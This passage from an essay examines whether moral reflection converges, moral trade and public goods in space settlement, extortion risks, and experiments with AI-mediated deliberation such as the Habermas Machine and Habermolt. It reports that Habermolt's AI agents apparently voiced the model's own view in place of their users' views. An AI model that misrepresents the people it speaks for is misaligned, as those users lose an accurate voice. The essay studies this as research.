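Cotton-Barratt is more optimistic about where reflection leads, and has the intuition that a fairly broad range of human starting points would lead to acceptable results. Cotton-Barratt also mostly accepts that moral views converge under a good enough decision-making process. The fallback is a weaker claim that even if good processes end in different places, people today may have no reason to prefer one of them to another.

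The weaker claim is easier to accept, but it gives much less reason to expect a good future. Suppose that ten good processes lead to ten different moral views, and that each resulting future scores 1 by the view that produced it and 0.05 by each of the others. Someone who thinks the ten views equally likely to be right would be indifferent between the processes and would expect a score of only 0.145 from whichever one humanity used, far short of a mostly-great future. If each future scored 0.8 by the other views, the expected score would be 0.82. So whether people end up with exactly the same view matters less than whether they would be happy with one another's results.

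Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that shared humanity is enough to produce such agreement. They think reflection might produce almost no agreement between beings with different preferences, agreement among humans but not with aliens or AI, or broad agreement among all three. They consider the second possibility the least likely, though many people expect it. Human nature seems too imprecise to lead everyone to the same narrow target, and if moral truth or the nature of experience leads people there, it should lead aliens and AI there too. This reasoning is persuasive for the exact design of a blissful mind, but much less so for the wrongness of torture or the value of friendship, where a common human psychology might be enough.

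Some proposals for AI try not to depend on people coming to agree, unlike "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims to support many people who pursue different goals. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should be accurate, honest, competent and predictable, since these traits help with almost any goal. Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, which courts, customs and negotiation hold together without agreement on values. All three proposals could help people live together. But people can agree on honesty and courts, as they do on health, because these are useful for almost any goal, and a peaceful society could still include communities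 that delete contented workers every four minutes.

People who are unsure whether reflection converges might still decide to trust it. If different ways of reflecting lead to one answer, they gain by following it, and if not, one result may seem as good as another. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, rejects the second half of this argument because people with firm convictions can lose something they care about by deferring to an arbitrary process. People with few convictions have little to lose, so trusting reflection makes more sense for someone with no opinion on population ethics than for someone who is sure that cruelty is wrong.

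Better evidence should resolve some moral disagreements whether or not there are moral truths. Suppose one owner cares about anything that can suffer but deletes digital workers because he believes they feel nothing. If they do suffer, learning this should change his mind. A second owner knows exactly what the workers feel, has considered every argument, and still sees nothing wrong with ending a contented life after four minutes. If there is a moral truth about this that people can recognise, he or his critics may eventually change their minds. If the truth is too alien for anyone to recognise, they could agree and all be wrong. If there is no moral truth about it, they might disagree forever without anyone being mistaken.

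## Whether people would act on their conclusions, and what bargaining could do instead

Even if the second owner changed his mind, he might keep deleting the workers. He could sincerely agree that it is wrong to end a contented life after four minutes, and also see that stopping would ruin his business. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this is the most likely way for moral convergence to fail. People hear the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity and accept them, but don't act on them.

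### Wanting whatever is best

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes two motives that can produce the same behavior. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would continue even after learning that something else was better, she is promoting the good "de re", because she cares about the poor and not about what is best. If she would switch, she is promoting the good "de dicto", because she wants to do whatever is in fact best. Moral reflection can completely change what someone with the de dicto motive does, but it can do little more than improve the tactics of someone devoted to a single cause.

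Some philosophers find the de dicto motive, the desire to do whatever is right, unattractive or even fetishistic. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who saves his drowning wife should be thinking of her, not of what morality permits. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if the best futures are a narrow target, humanity would hit it only by coincidence unless some people were trying to. The two positions are compatible, because personal motives like the husband's don't prevent a parliament from asking what would be best when it divides up galaxies.

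But affection can also make people refuse to follow their reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special weight, and would spend the money on someone else. You would not have learned anything new about the present, which your partner would enjoy just as much. Most people would probably buy it anyway. They would not be acting against their judgement, because they don't accept that this wiser self has any authority over them. Refusing to defer to that self seems healthy in a marriage but more worrying in someone who decides what happens to ten million digital workers.

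Other people will accept reflection only if it cannot threaten the beliefs they favour. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to advance it rather than whether it is mistaken. An environmentalist might have an AI think for a thousand subjective years about how to protect wilderness, but never let it ask whether wilderness matters. MacAskill expects some religious believers and ideologues to use technology to filter what they hear, or edit their own minds, so that they never consider alternatives to their beliefs.

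People may also avoid learning what would oblige them to change. Some philosophers think anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it. If so, people who want to keep their money have a reason to avoid being convinced that they should give it away, which may be why lectures about charity are so unwelcome. Others think a moral belief need not motivate at all, in which case people can accept that they have a duty to give and still ignore it.

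Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a patient AI adviser could usually persuade people by explaining the reasoning step by step, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. They compare it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The students bought less meat after one discussion, which suggests that people can act on a new conclusion if it is close to what they already believe. The conclusions that matter most for the far future may be much further from their current beliefs.

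### Whether wealth would make people generous

A more hopeful argument relies on abundance. People soon satisfy most of their selfish wants, since one person can only consume so much, but there is nearly always someone else to help. So as people become millions of times richer, they might end up spending most of their money on doing good, even if they only weakly want to.

For example, suppose a woman gets √x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself, and 0.001 units from each dollar she spends on others. She would spend her first $250,000 on herself and give away the rest, because each dollar beyond that satisfies her more if she gives it away. With $1 million she would give away 75%, and with $1 billion more than 99.9%.

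Now suppose that she also likes building shrines to herself, and that each dollar spent on them gives her 0.002 units however many she already has. She will spend $62,500 on ordinary comforts and the rest on shrines, and others will get nothing no matter how rich she becomes. So as people get richer, their extra money goes to whichever want is slowest to be satisfied, and that want need not be altruistic. People might want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or more and more copies of themselves, or larger works of art than their rivals have. MacAskill's summary for Forethought, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that some might collect galaxies like stamps. Others might have a mistaken ideology that can absorb any amount of money.

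Today's billionaires are the nearest thing to a test of whether people would act on their moral conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought bases this rough estimate of giving partly on the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth.

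More recent wealth totals hardly change the result. Forbes counted $20.1 trillion in March 2026 (Bernama, *Global billionaire wealth tops US$20 trillion as Forbes list hits record 3,428*, 2026), while *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports $15.1 trillion. If giving is still about $50 billion, the share is between 5% and 7%.

The figure is weaker evidence of selfishness than it seems, because billionaires reinvest most of their income. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend. Someone who gives little now may be selfish, or may plan to give later.

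Many people who promise to give later don't. Signers of the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, promise to give away at least half their wealth. Fortune (2025) reported that of the 22 American signers who had died, only eight had kept the promise by then. Among the living signers from 2010, only one couple had given away half. A larger test has just begun with Anthropic's seven founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares in the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values these at $112 billion at the offering price, more than twice what Forethought estimates all billionaires give in a year. But Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the pledge is described as voluntary and revocable in the company's filing.

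Altruists might also come to own more of the world by being patient, since people who want to help future generations have a reason to save. But if altruists start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%, they will need about 240 years to own half. People may have divided up space long before then. People who aren't altruists could also be patient, for example by saving for centuries to build a bigger shrine.

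### Trading with people who want something else

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a future where only a minority reaches the right moral view and acts on it, and gets most of what it wants by bargaining with everyone else. Ord calls this moral trade, an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better, even though their moral views differ. For example, Bob, who cares about litter, could agree to recycle if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops littering.

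The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and care only about the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians care about every galaxy equally. The utilitarians start with a claim to 0.1% of everything, including the Milky Way. Without trade, they get about 0.1% of what they want, and the majority owns billions of galaxies it has no use for. If the majority traded those galaxies for the utilitarians' 0.1% of the Milky Way, it would have everything it wants, and the utilitarians would have all but about one 20-billionth of what they want.

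The deal works because the two groups value different things, and neither has to change its mind about ethics. Groups could also trade if they differ in how soon they want resources, how much risk they accept, or which kinds of star system they prefer. Superintelligence might help by making unbreakable contracts and finding deals that people would never find themselves.

AI systems can already bargain with each other. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, using instructions that competition entrants had written, and found that principles from human negotiation theory still mattered. This is some evidence that AI could handle the bargaining, but not much evidence about moral trade, where people would first have to tell their agents what they value.

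Trade could also help the digital workers, because their owners delete them to save money, not out of malice. If keeping a worker alive costs its owner a cent, anyone who values its life at more than a cent could pay the owner to do so. MacAskill thinks that with better ways to make such agreements, people who care about animals could pay to end factory farming, though perhaps not all animal farming.

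The best time for these bargains is hard to choose. Before people become very rich, many of them might happily accept a pleasant life in the Milky Way and let others have the rest. Once they have everything they can use nearby, their remaining wants may be insatiable, and distant galaxies will cost more. This favours trading early, but people who do so will not yet have reflected. Someone who sells a billion galaxies and then becomes a total utilitarian will have made a terrible mistake.

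### Rivals who want everything

Trade helps Anna and Ben much less. They are the two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best. If they divide a star equally, each gets half of what they want. To improve on that, they need a kind of mind that both consider more than half as good as their own favourite. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom might manage this by agreeing to create beings who are both blissful and wise. But Anna and Ben each consider the other's plan nearly worthless, so they are unlikely to find such a compromise.

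People with similar views can be poor trading partners. Followers of two different gods may both want to fill the universe with worship, but no act of worship serves both gods. Either group could probably get a better deal from an environmentalist, whose goals compete less with its own.

Much depends, then, on how many people have unlimited wants, and how many of those people want the right thing. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this with three groups. "Bodhisattvas" are committed to the correct values and can use unlimited resources. "Rivals" can also use unlimited resources, but for something incompatible with those values. "Easygoers" are content with the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. If an auction divides up space, the bodhisattvas and rivals split everything far away, so the future achieves B/(B + R) of the possible value, where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas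 and rivals.

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. If 100 people hold all the power, they probably include neither, and the bodhisattvas' expected share is only about 1%. It rises to 43% with 10,000 people in power and to almost exactly 50% with a million. This is a reason, besides the injustice, to prevent a small group from taking control.

But if rivals are a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, the share never rises above about 1%, however many people have power. *Convergence and Compromise* is closer to this gloomier case. It roughly guesses that if one person in 10,000 is altruistic in the relevant way, such people will make up about one in 1,000 of those with wants that never run out. Neither estimate rests on data, yet the gap between 50% and 0.1% accounts for most of the difference between a great future and a mediocre one.

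### Threats and bans

MacAskill's biggest worry about widely shared power and trade is extortion. If people will pay to keep digital workers alive, a firm can create a million more just to be paid not to delete them. It could also design workers who suffer, and charge for not switching them on. Buyers might not be able to tell a real business from a threat, and paying encourages others to try the same thing.

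If the victims refuse, the firm may carry out its threat, and even a few such cases could spoil the future. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. If bads count as much as goods, this lowers the value of the future by only two percentage points, one for the good those resources could have done and one for the harm. If bads count a hundred times as much, the future becomes worse than nothing. Decent people may also lose out when nobody carries out a threat, because they keep paying and are less willing to make threats themselves.

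DiGiovanni points out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AI systems may be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. This could make trade easier, because strangers can trust each other if their contract is unbreakable, but it could also make threats worse, because an extortionist could prove that he isn't bluffing.

There may be partial remedies. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies bargainers who are willing to renegotiate when their demands conflict. Under its assumptions, each can secure at least what they would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. That minimum may be very low, and the paper proves that renegotiation guarantees nothing better. Laws against blackmail help today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that rival groups would all accept a legal definition that covered every harmful threat. They have not studied the problem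 closely, and there is little public work on it, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

A majority can also block trade by banning what it does not value. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly but most voters do not care for. If the best possible experience turned out to be a strange state of bliss, a future democracy might ban it for similar reasons, and no offer from the minority would get the ban lifted.

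Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would probably satisfy most moral views that don't demand unlimited resources, provided people could prevent threats and unwise bans. They are doubtful about the views that do demand unlimited resources.

### Things that everyone wants a little

Anna and Ben might still do well if they both care, even slightly, about the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is about this possibility. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants it is glad when it exists, whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each would like the others to pay.

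Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty provided everyone else did. In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving it away is worth only a cent to him. But if a law makes every noble give a dollar, he loses one dollar and the peasants receive a thousand, which is worth ten dollars to him. So every noble could vote for the tax even though none would donate.

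Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply this to space. In their model, each person's satisfaction is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g, where x is what they spend on their own comforts, y is what they spend on simulated copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. The essay compares three ways people might control $100 trillion.

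| Who controls the money | Own comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar someone gives up brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 units to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. Nobody has become less selfish, but 99% of the money goes to something they all value.

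This result is surprisingly hard to achieve by voluntary agreement. Suppose a contract takes a dollar from each signer, but only if at least 90% of people sign. Everyone has some reason to hold back and hope that enough others will sign. In an example from the essay's appendix, a successful contract would be worth $900 to each of 100 million people and cost each signer $1, but its estimated chance of success is only 0.001%. People might even edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour governments that share power widely and can tax people for the goods they vote for, even though this forces some to pay for things they don't want.

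Another, stranger proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many beings who reason alike, one person's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Someone who funds the shared good can then expect many distant strangers to do the same, which removes the temptation to leave it to others. Even a dictator would have this reason to contribute, but only if they accepted an unusual theory of rational choice.

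The model also assumes that people will spend more on the shared good when each dollar achieves more. But the essay acknowledges that people who learn that some charities are far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. They may set aside a fixed share for doing good, which cooperation would not increase. A commenter on *Moral public goods* suspects that people give mainly to seem good, even if only to themselves, since otherwise they would try much harder to coordinate. If so, the nobles may prefer giving alms to voting for a tax.

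People might also cooperate with too narrow a group. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on the nation a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on what all humanity wants. The nationalist would then get ten times as much satisfaction from joining a billion fellow nationalists as from joining all ten billion people, and so would spend the money on national glory.

### How much reflection this requires

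If bargaining works, most people may not need to examine their values very deeply. *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people now alive would become bodhisattvas. Its guesses are that between 0.1% and 50% would be committed enough to doing good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would have started from the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in a million, which is still about 8,000 people, to one in four.

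On these guesses, getting more people to commit could help more than improving methods of reflection. If only 10% of committed people reflect well, perfect methods could raise the number of bodhisattvas tenfold. But if only 0.1% of people are committed, increasing that share could raise the number much further. An AI coach that improves people's reasoning may do little to make them care.

Wider reflection would still affect which shared goals people fund. After very little thought, they might all agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly or to leave most of space as an empty nature reserve. They might fund only humanlike minds when other kinds could flourish more. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that once people can cooperate, how much they care about shared goals may matter less than which goals they share. A population that cared only slightly about the right goals could then do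 better than one that cared intensely about the wrong ones.

Without some way to cooperate, however, reflection could be close to useless. The ten billion people acting separately might all have the correct moral view and still spend nothing on it, because each cares more about copies of themselves. Similarly, if the owner who now regrets deleting his workers stops alone, his competitors will take his customers and delete their own workers instead. He may therefore want a law against it long before he is willing to stop by himself.

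## What happens when AI helps groups deliberate

The owner who regrets deleting digital workers would have to persuade other people, including some of his competitors, to get a law against it. Such discussions often go badly because confident speakers dominate, meetings take time and money, and some people exaggerate their views to sway the result. Several research teams have tested whether AI can help, mostly on ordinary questions of public policy.

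### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the landmark experiment, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The system acts as a mediator, collecting each side's views in private and then proposing a text that everyone might accept.

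For example, five people might be considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and, usually, some reasons.
2. A language model reads the five paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
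4. The system combines these predictions as if it were counting votes in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The five people rank those drafts themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
6. Each person privately criticises it. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group ranks these too.
7. Everyone chooses between the first statement and the winning revision.

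The five never talk to one another. The researchers had trained both models on the ratings and rankings of earlier participants.

The researchers compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one random member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Participants tended to like longer statements, and the machine's were about 20 words longer. After the researchers adjusted for length, participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

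In three other sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms. People ranked those statements lower than the ones that used the criticisms.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person who switches sides changes it by 40 points, so the average rise was equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Something about mediation therefore seems to increase agreement, but the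 mediator may not have to be an AI, because in an exploratory analysis views converged to a similar degree when the human mediator's statement had won.

Minorities had more than their share of influence on the revised statements, but opinion in the groups still moved towards the majority. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The researchers estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the majority gained supporters in about 30% of discussions, and the minority in only 20% to 26%.

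Finally, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK used the system in three weekly sessions, and every group discussed the same nine questions. On five questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the evidence for this shift was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

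This is a small example of what supporters of collective reflection hope for, since the groups moved in the same direction without consulting one another. The researchers looked for evidence that slanted statements explained the shifts and found none. But all the groups came from one country, used the same system, and heard no experts. Someone who welcomes the shift on asylum may dislike the one on national pride, and the experiment can't show whether either was an improvement.

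### Criticisms of the machine

Some critics object to the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that any choice of what to optimise, or how to combine rankings, implies a view about what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's findings but calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic life.

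Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, worry about the method because the system infers how much people would approve of each draft instead of asking them. If the second model wrongly infers someone's preferences, it may eliminate the draft that person would have ranked first before anyone in the group sees it.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise several problems with their own system. Participants could misstate their opinions to influence the result. People who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they agreed. The system also combines opinions without checking whether they are well informed. In a very large group, a system optimized for approval might produce short, bland statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand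 residents into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. This would let people inspect each stage, but three rounds of compromise could make the final text blander.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. An assembly that used AI might therefore underrepresent the people most likely to distrust its conclusions.

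### Preparing people to talk

Later studies seem to have changed the original experiment's design more often than they have repeated it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (October 2026) studied the effect of AI that helps people before they meet but takes no part in their discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition.

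Before the discussion, some groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked each person what they thought, what they knew, and how an opponent might reason, but didn't supply arguments. Other groups answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored the discussions on a standard index, which gives higher scores for justifying positions, respecting counterarguments and looking for consensus.

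The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions. About 62% of them scored above the median video group (50% would mean no effect). Writing alone made no detectable difference. Chatbot users also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents, and a slightly better grasp of their opponents' reasons, than the writers did. People in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same total amount, but more of the chatbot users' change came before the discussion began.

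One weakness is that the same model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have led people to argue in a style that it scores highly. The researchers found good agreement when they compared its scores with another model's and checked 108 messages by hand, which makes this less likely.

### Deliberation without AI, and how groups become extreme

The chatbot helped only in groups whose members disagreed. In the 88 groups whose members all began on the same side, discussions were worse overall and the chatbot made no detectable difference. Participants who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video.

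Psychologists have long known that discussion can make like-minded groups more extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, people in Boulder were more liberal, people in Colorado Springs were more conservative, and most groups were more united than before. The two cities moved in opposite directions, so they can't both have moved closer to the truth, yet both would probably have scored well on the Habermas Machine's measure of agreement.

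Better-organised discussion can avoid this without any AI. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in moderated groups without asking them to agree, and then survey them again. James Fishkin, who devised the method, and his colleagues reported on one such event in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five major issues. Compared with a control group, they became less polarised in their views on policy and less hostile to the other party.

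A deliberative poll changes many things at once, so it is hard to know whether the briefings, the moderators or the mixture of people produced its effects. It is also expensive. AI might reduce the cost. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. But neither kind of moderator can supply disagreement that the group lacks. If most of a society shares a moral mistake, most of a representative sample probably will too.

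### Asking which values are wiser

These experiments all asked people what they thought or which text they preferred. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, instead asked 500 Americans which values were wiser, to produce a set of values on which developers could train AI. The sample was representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion or one from a parent whose son would not do his homework.

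GPT-4 interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about important choices in their own life. It then summarised what they cared about on a "values card". One card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another about finding older people in her life who could help her gain perspective. An adviser could do both, even if the two cards came from people who would vote differently on abortion law.

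The researchers call one value wiser than another in a given situation if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network of 85 values and 100 arrows the "moral graph".

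The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method Google developed for web pages. If many people judge B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, then C gets some of B's support even if few people voted for C directly. This could help a group learn from the few members who understand a question best. As the researchers counted more votes, "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose to the top under PageRank. It slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes. This is encouraging, though it concerns one value in one scenario.

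About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A.

It is less clear that participants were recognising wisdom. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain, and GPT-4 writes plausible stories well enough that it could probably make many of the opposite changes look wise too. Researchers could check this by showing other participants a story in which someone moves from the supposedly wiser value to the less wise one. If they approved of that too, the votes would mostly measure how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the model could affect the results, and suggest using real people's accounts instead.

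The follow-up work is more ambitious but mostly untested. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) want institutions such as markets and regulators, as well as AI, to respond to values of this richer kind. They argue that a list of preferences leaves out people's reasons, which makes the rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste. This is a good argument for recording reasons, but they describe such models of value as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a more practical next step, which is to fine-tune an open model on this kind of data with a $5,550 grant.

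### Agreeing on very little

A group can agree on a statement because it is wise or because it hardly commits them to anything. Klingefjord and colleagues cite a project in which Anthropic asked members of the public to propose and vote on principles for its AI. One principle that won broad support was "The AI should always do the right thing." Nobody could object to this, but it doesn't help decide how the AI should answer the girl's question.

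In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions while the user is away. The agents propose and rank statements, and the site combines the rankings to choose a winner. The researchers compared this method with nine others on ten discussions and had two AI models judge the results.

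The site's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' users, but the two judges gave these statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. When the researchers instead told a single model to write a specific statement, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated this statement far less representative, while the other rated it only slightly less so. On this evidence, there is a trade-off between representing users and being specific, but its size is uncertain.

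The Habermas Machine did better than this in groups of five, where outside raters found its statements more informative than the human ones. But high approval alone is weak evidence of progress. Anna and Ben, the two utilitarians, could both endorse "create as much happiness as possible" and still reject each other's plans.

### Those who are not in the room

Suppose five owners of digital workers use the Habermas Machine to decide whether to keep deleting the workers after four minutes. Three see nothing wrong with deletion, and two would rather store the workers. The machine accounts for the two dissenters' criticisms, and all five owners endorse a statement that they should avoid "needless" deletion. The process is fair to every participant, but the workers' interests count only as far as the owners happen to care about them.

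Inviting more people would not solve this. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that the most powerful AI systems should follow the "will of humanity", which they define as every living person's considered judgements about possible futures. Even a complete collection of these judgements would include none from chickens, digital minds or future people. The moral graph has the same gap, and Klingefjord and colleagues list its restriction to human values as a limitation.

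AI agents could perhaps speak for people who are absent, but the agents on Habermolt had trouble representing even users who could explain themselves. When the agents wrote opinions from their notes, those opinions were more alike than ones based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view instead of the user's. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion.

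An AI agent representing chickens would have less evidence to work from, and no chicken could correct it. It might mostly repeat what its developers, or the writers of its training data, already thought about chickens. Still, if an agent asked the five owners what deletion was like for the workers, their discussion would be better than one in which nobody raised the question.

### What would count as better judgement

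These experiments measured approval, agreement, the quality of discussion, or how fair the process seemed, but none measured whether anyone's moral judgement improved. A slaveholder who gave detailed reasons, answered objections politely and offered compromises would have scored well on Li and colleagues' index.

A change of opinion is also hard to interpret. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration after talking to an AI. This person may have reconsidered the issue, been tired, or deferred to an AI that sounded confident. The researchers would prefer such tools to help people understand their own values and opposing ones, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

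Political theorists have a related idea called meta-consensus. According to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), a group reaches it by agreeing on which values are legitimate, which reasons are credible and which options are open, even if its members still disagree about what to do. Researchers can also test whether people who weigh the considerations similarly favour similar policies. The test would expose people whose votes have little to do with their stated reasons. But the five owners could easily pass it if they all cared only about profit.

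Another possible measure is whether people respond to the right things. Researchers could describe an invented species to many groups, telling half that it feels pain and half that it does not. They could also vary something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the animal is cute. If deliberation improves judgement, the groups' conclusions should come to depend more on the pain and less on the cuteness. The researchers would have to assume that pain matters and cuteness doesn't, but they wouldn't have to decide in advance how people ought to treat the species.

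Researchers could also start separate groups on opposite sides of a question, give them different AI mediators, and see whether their views converge. If the groups moved towards each other, and still held their new views a year later after reading the best objections, good reasons would be a more plausible explanation than social pressure or a biased mediator. The Habermas Machine experiments surveyed people only immediately before and after their discussions, so they can't show whether the changes lasted a year.

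Such tests work best on questions where people already disagree or where researchers know what ought to matter. They would be much less useful when every group starts with the same mistake and no researcher has noticed it.

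## How AI advice changes individual moral judgement

Most people who ask AI for moral advice do so with nobody else there to object. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Many of these conversations concern moral questions, such as whether to apologise or break a promise. If the advice makes people slightly better at judging such questions, the gain across hundreds of millions of users could be large. But the advice could also change the views of just as many people without improving anyone's judgement.

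### An adviser, a questioner and an opponent

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers before any chatbot could hold a serious conversation. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, but their adviser would take account of each user's principles and values. If a woman who opposes cruelty to animals asked where to eat, the software would check how each restaurant's suppliers keep their chickens and tell her which restaurants fit her principles.

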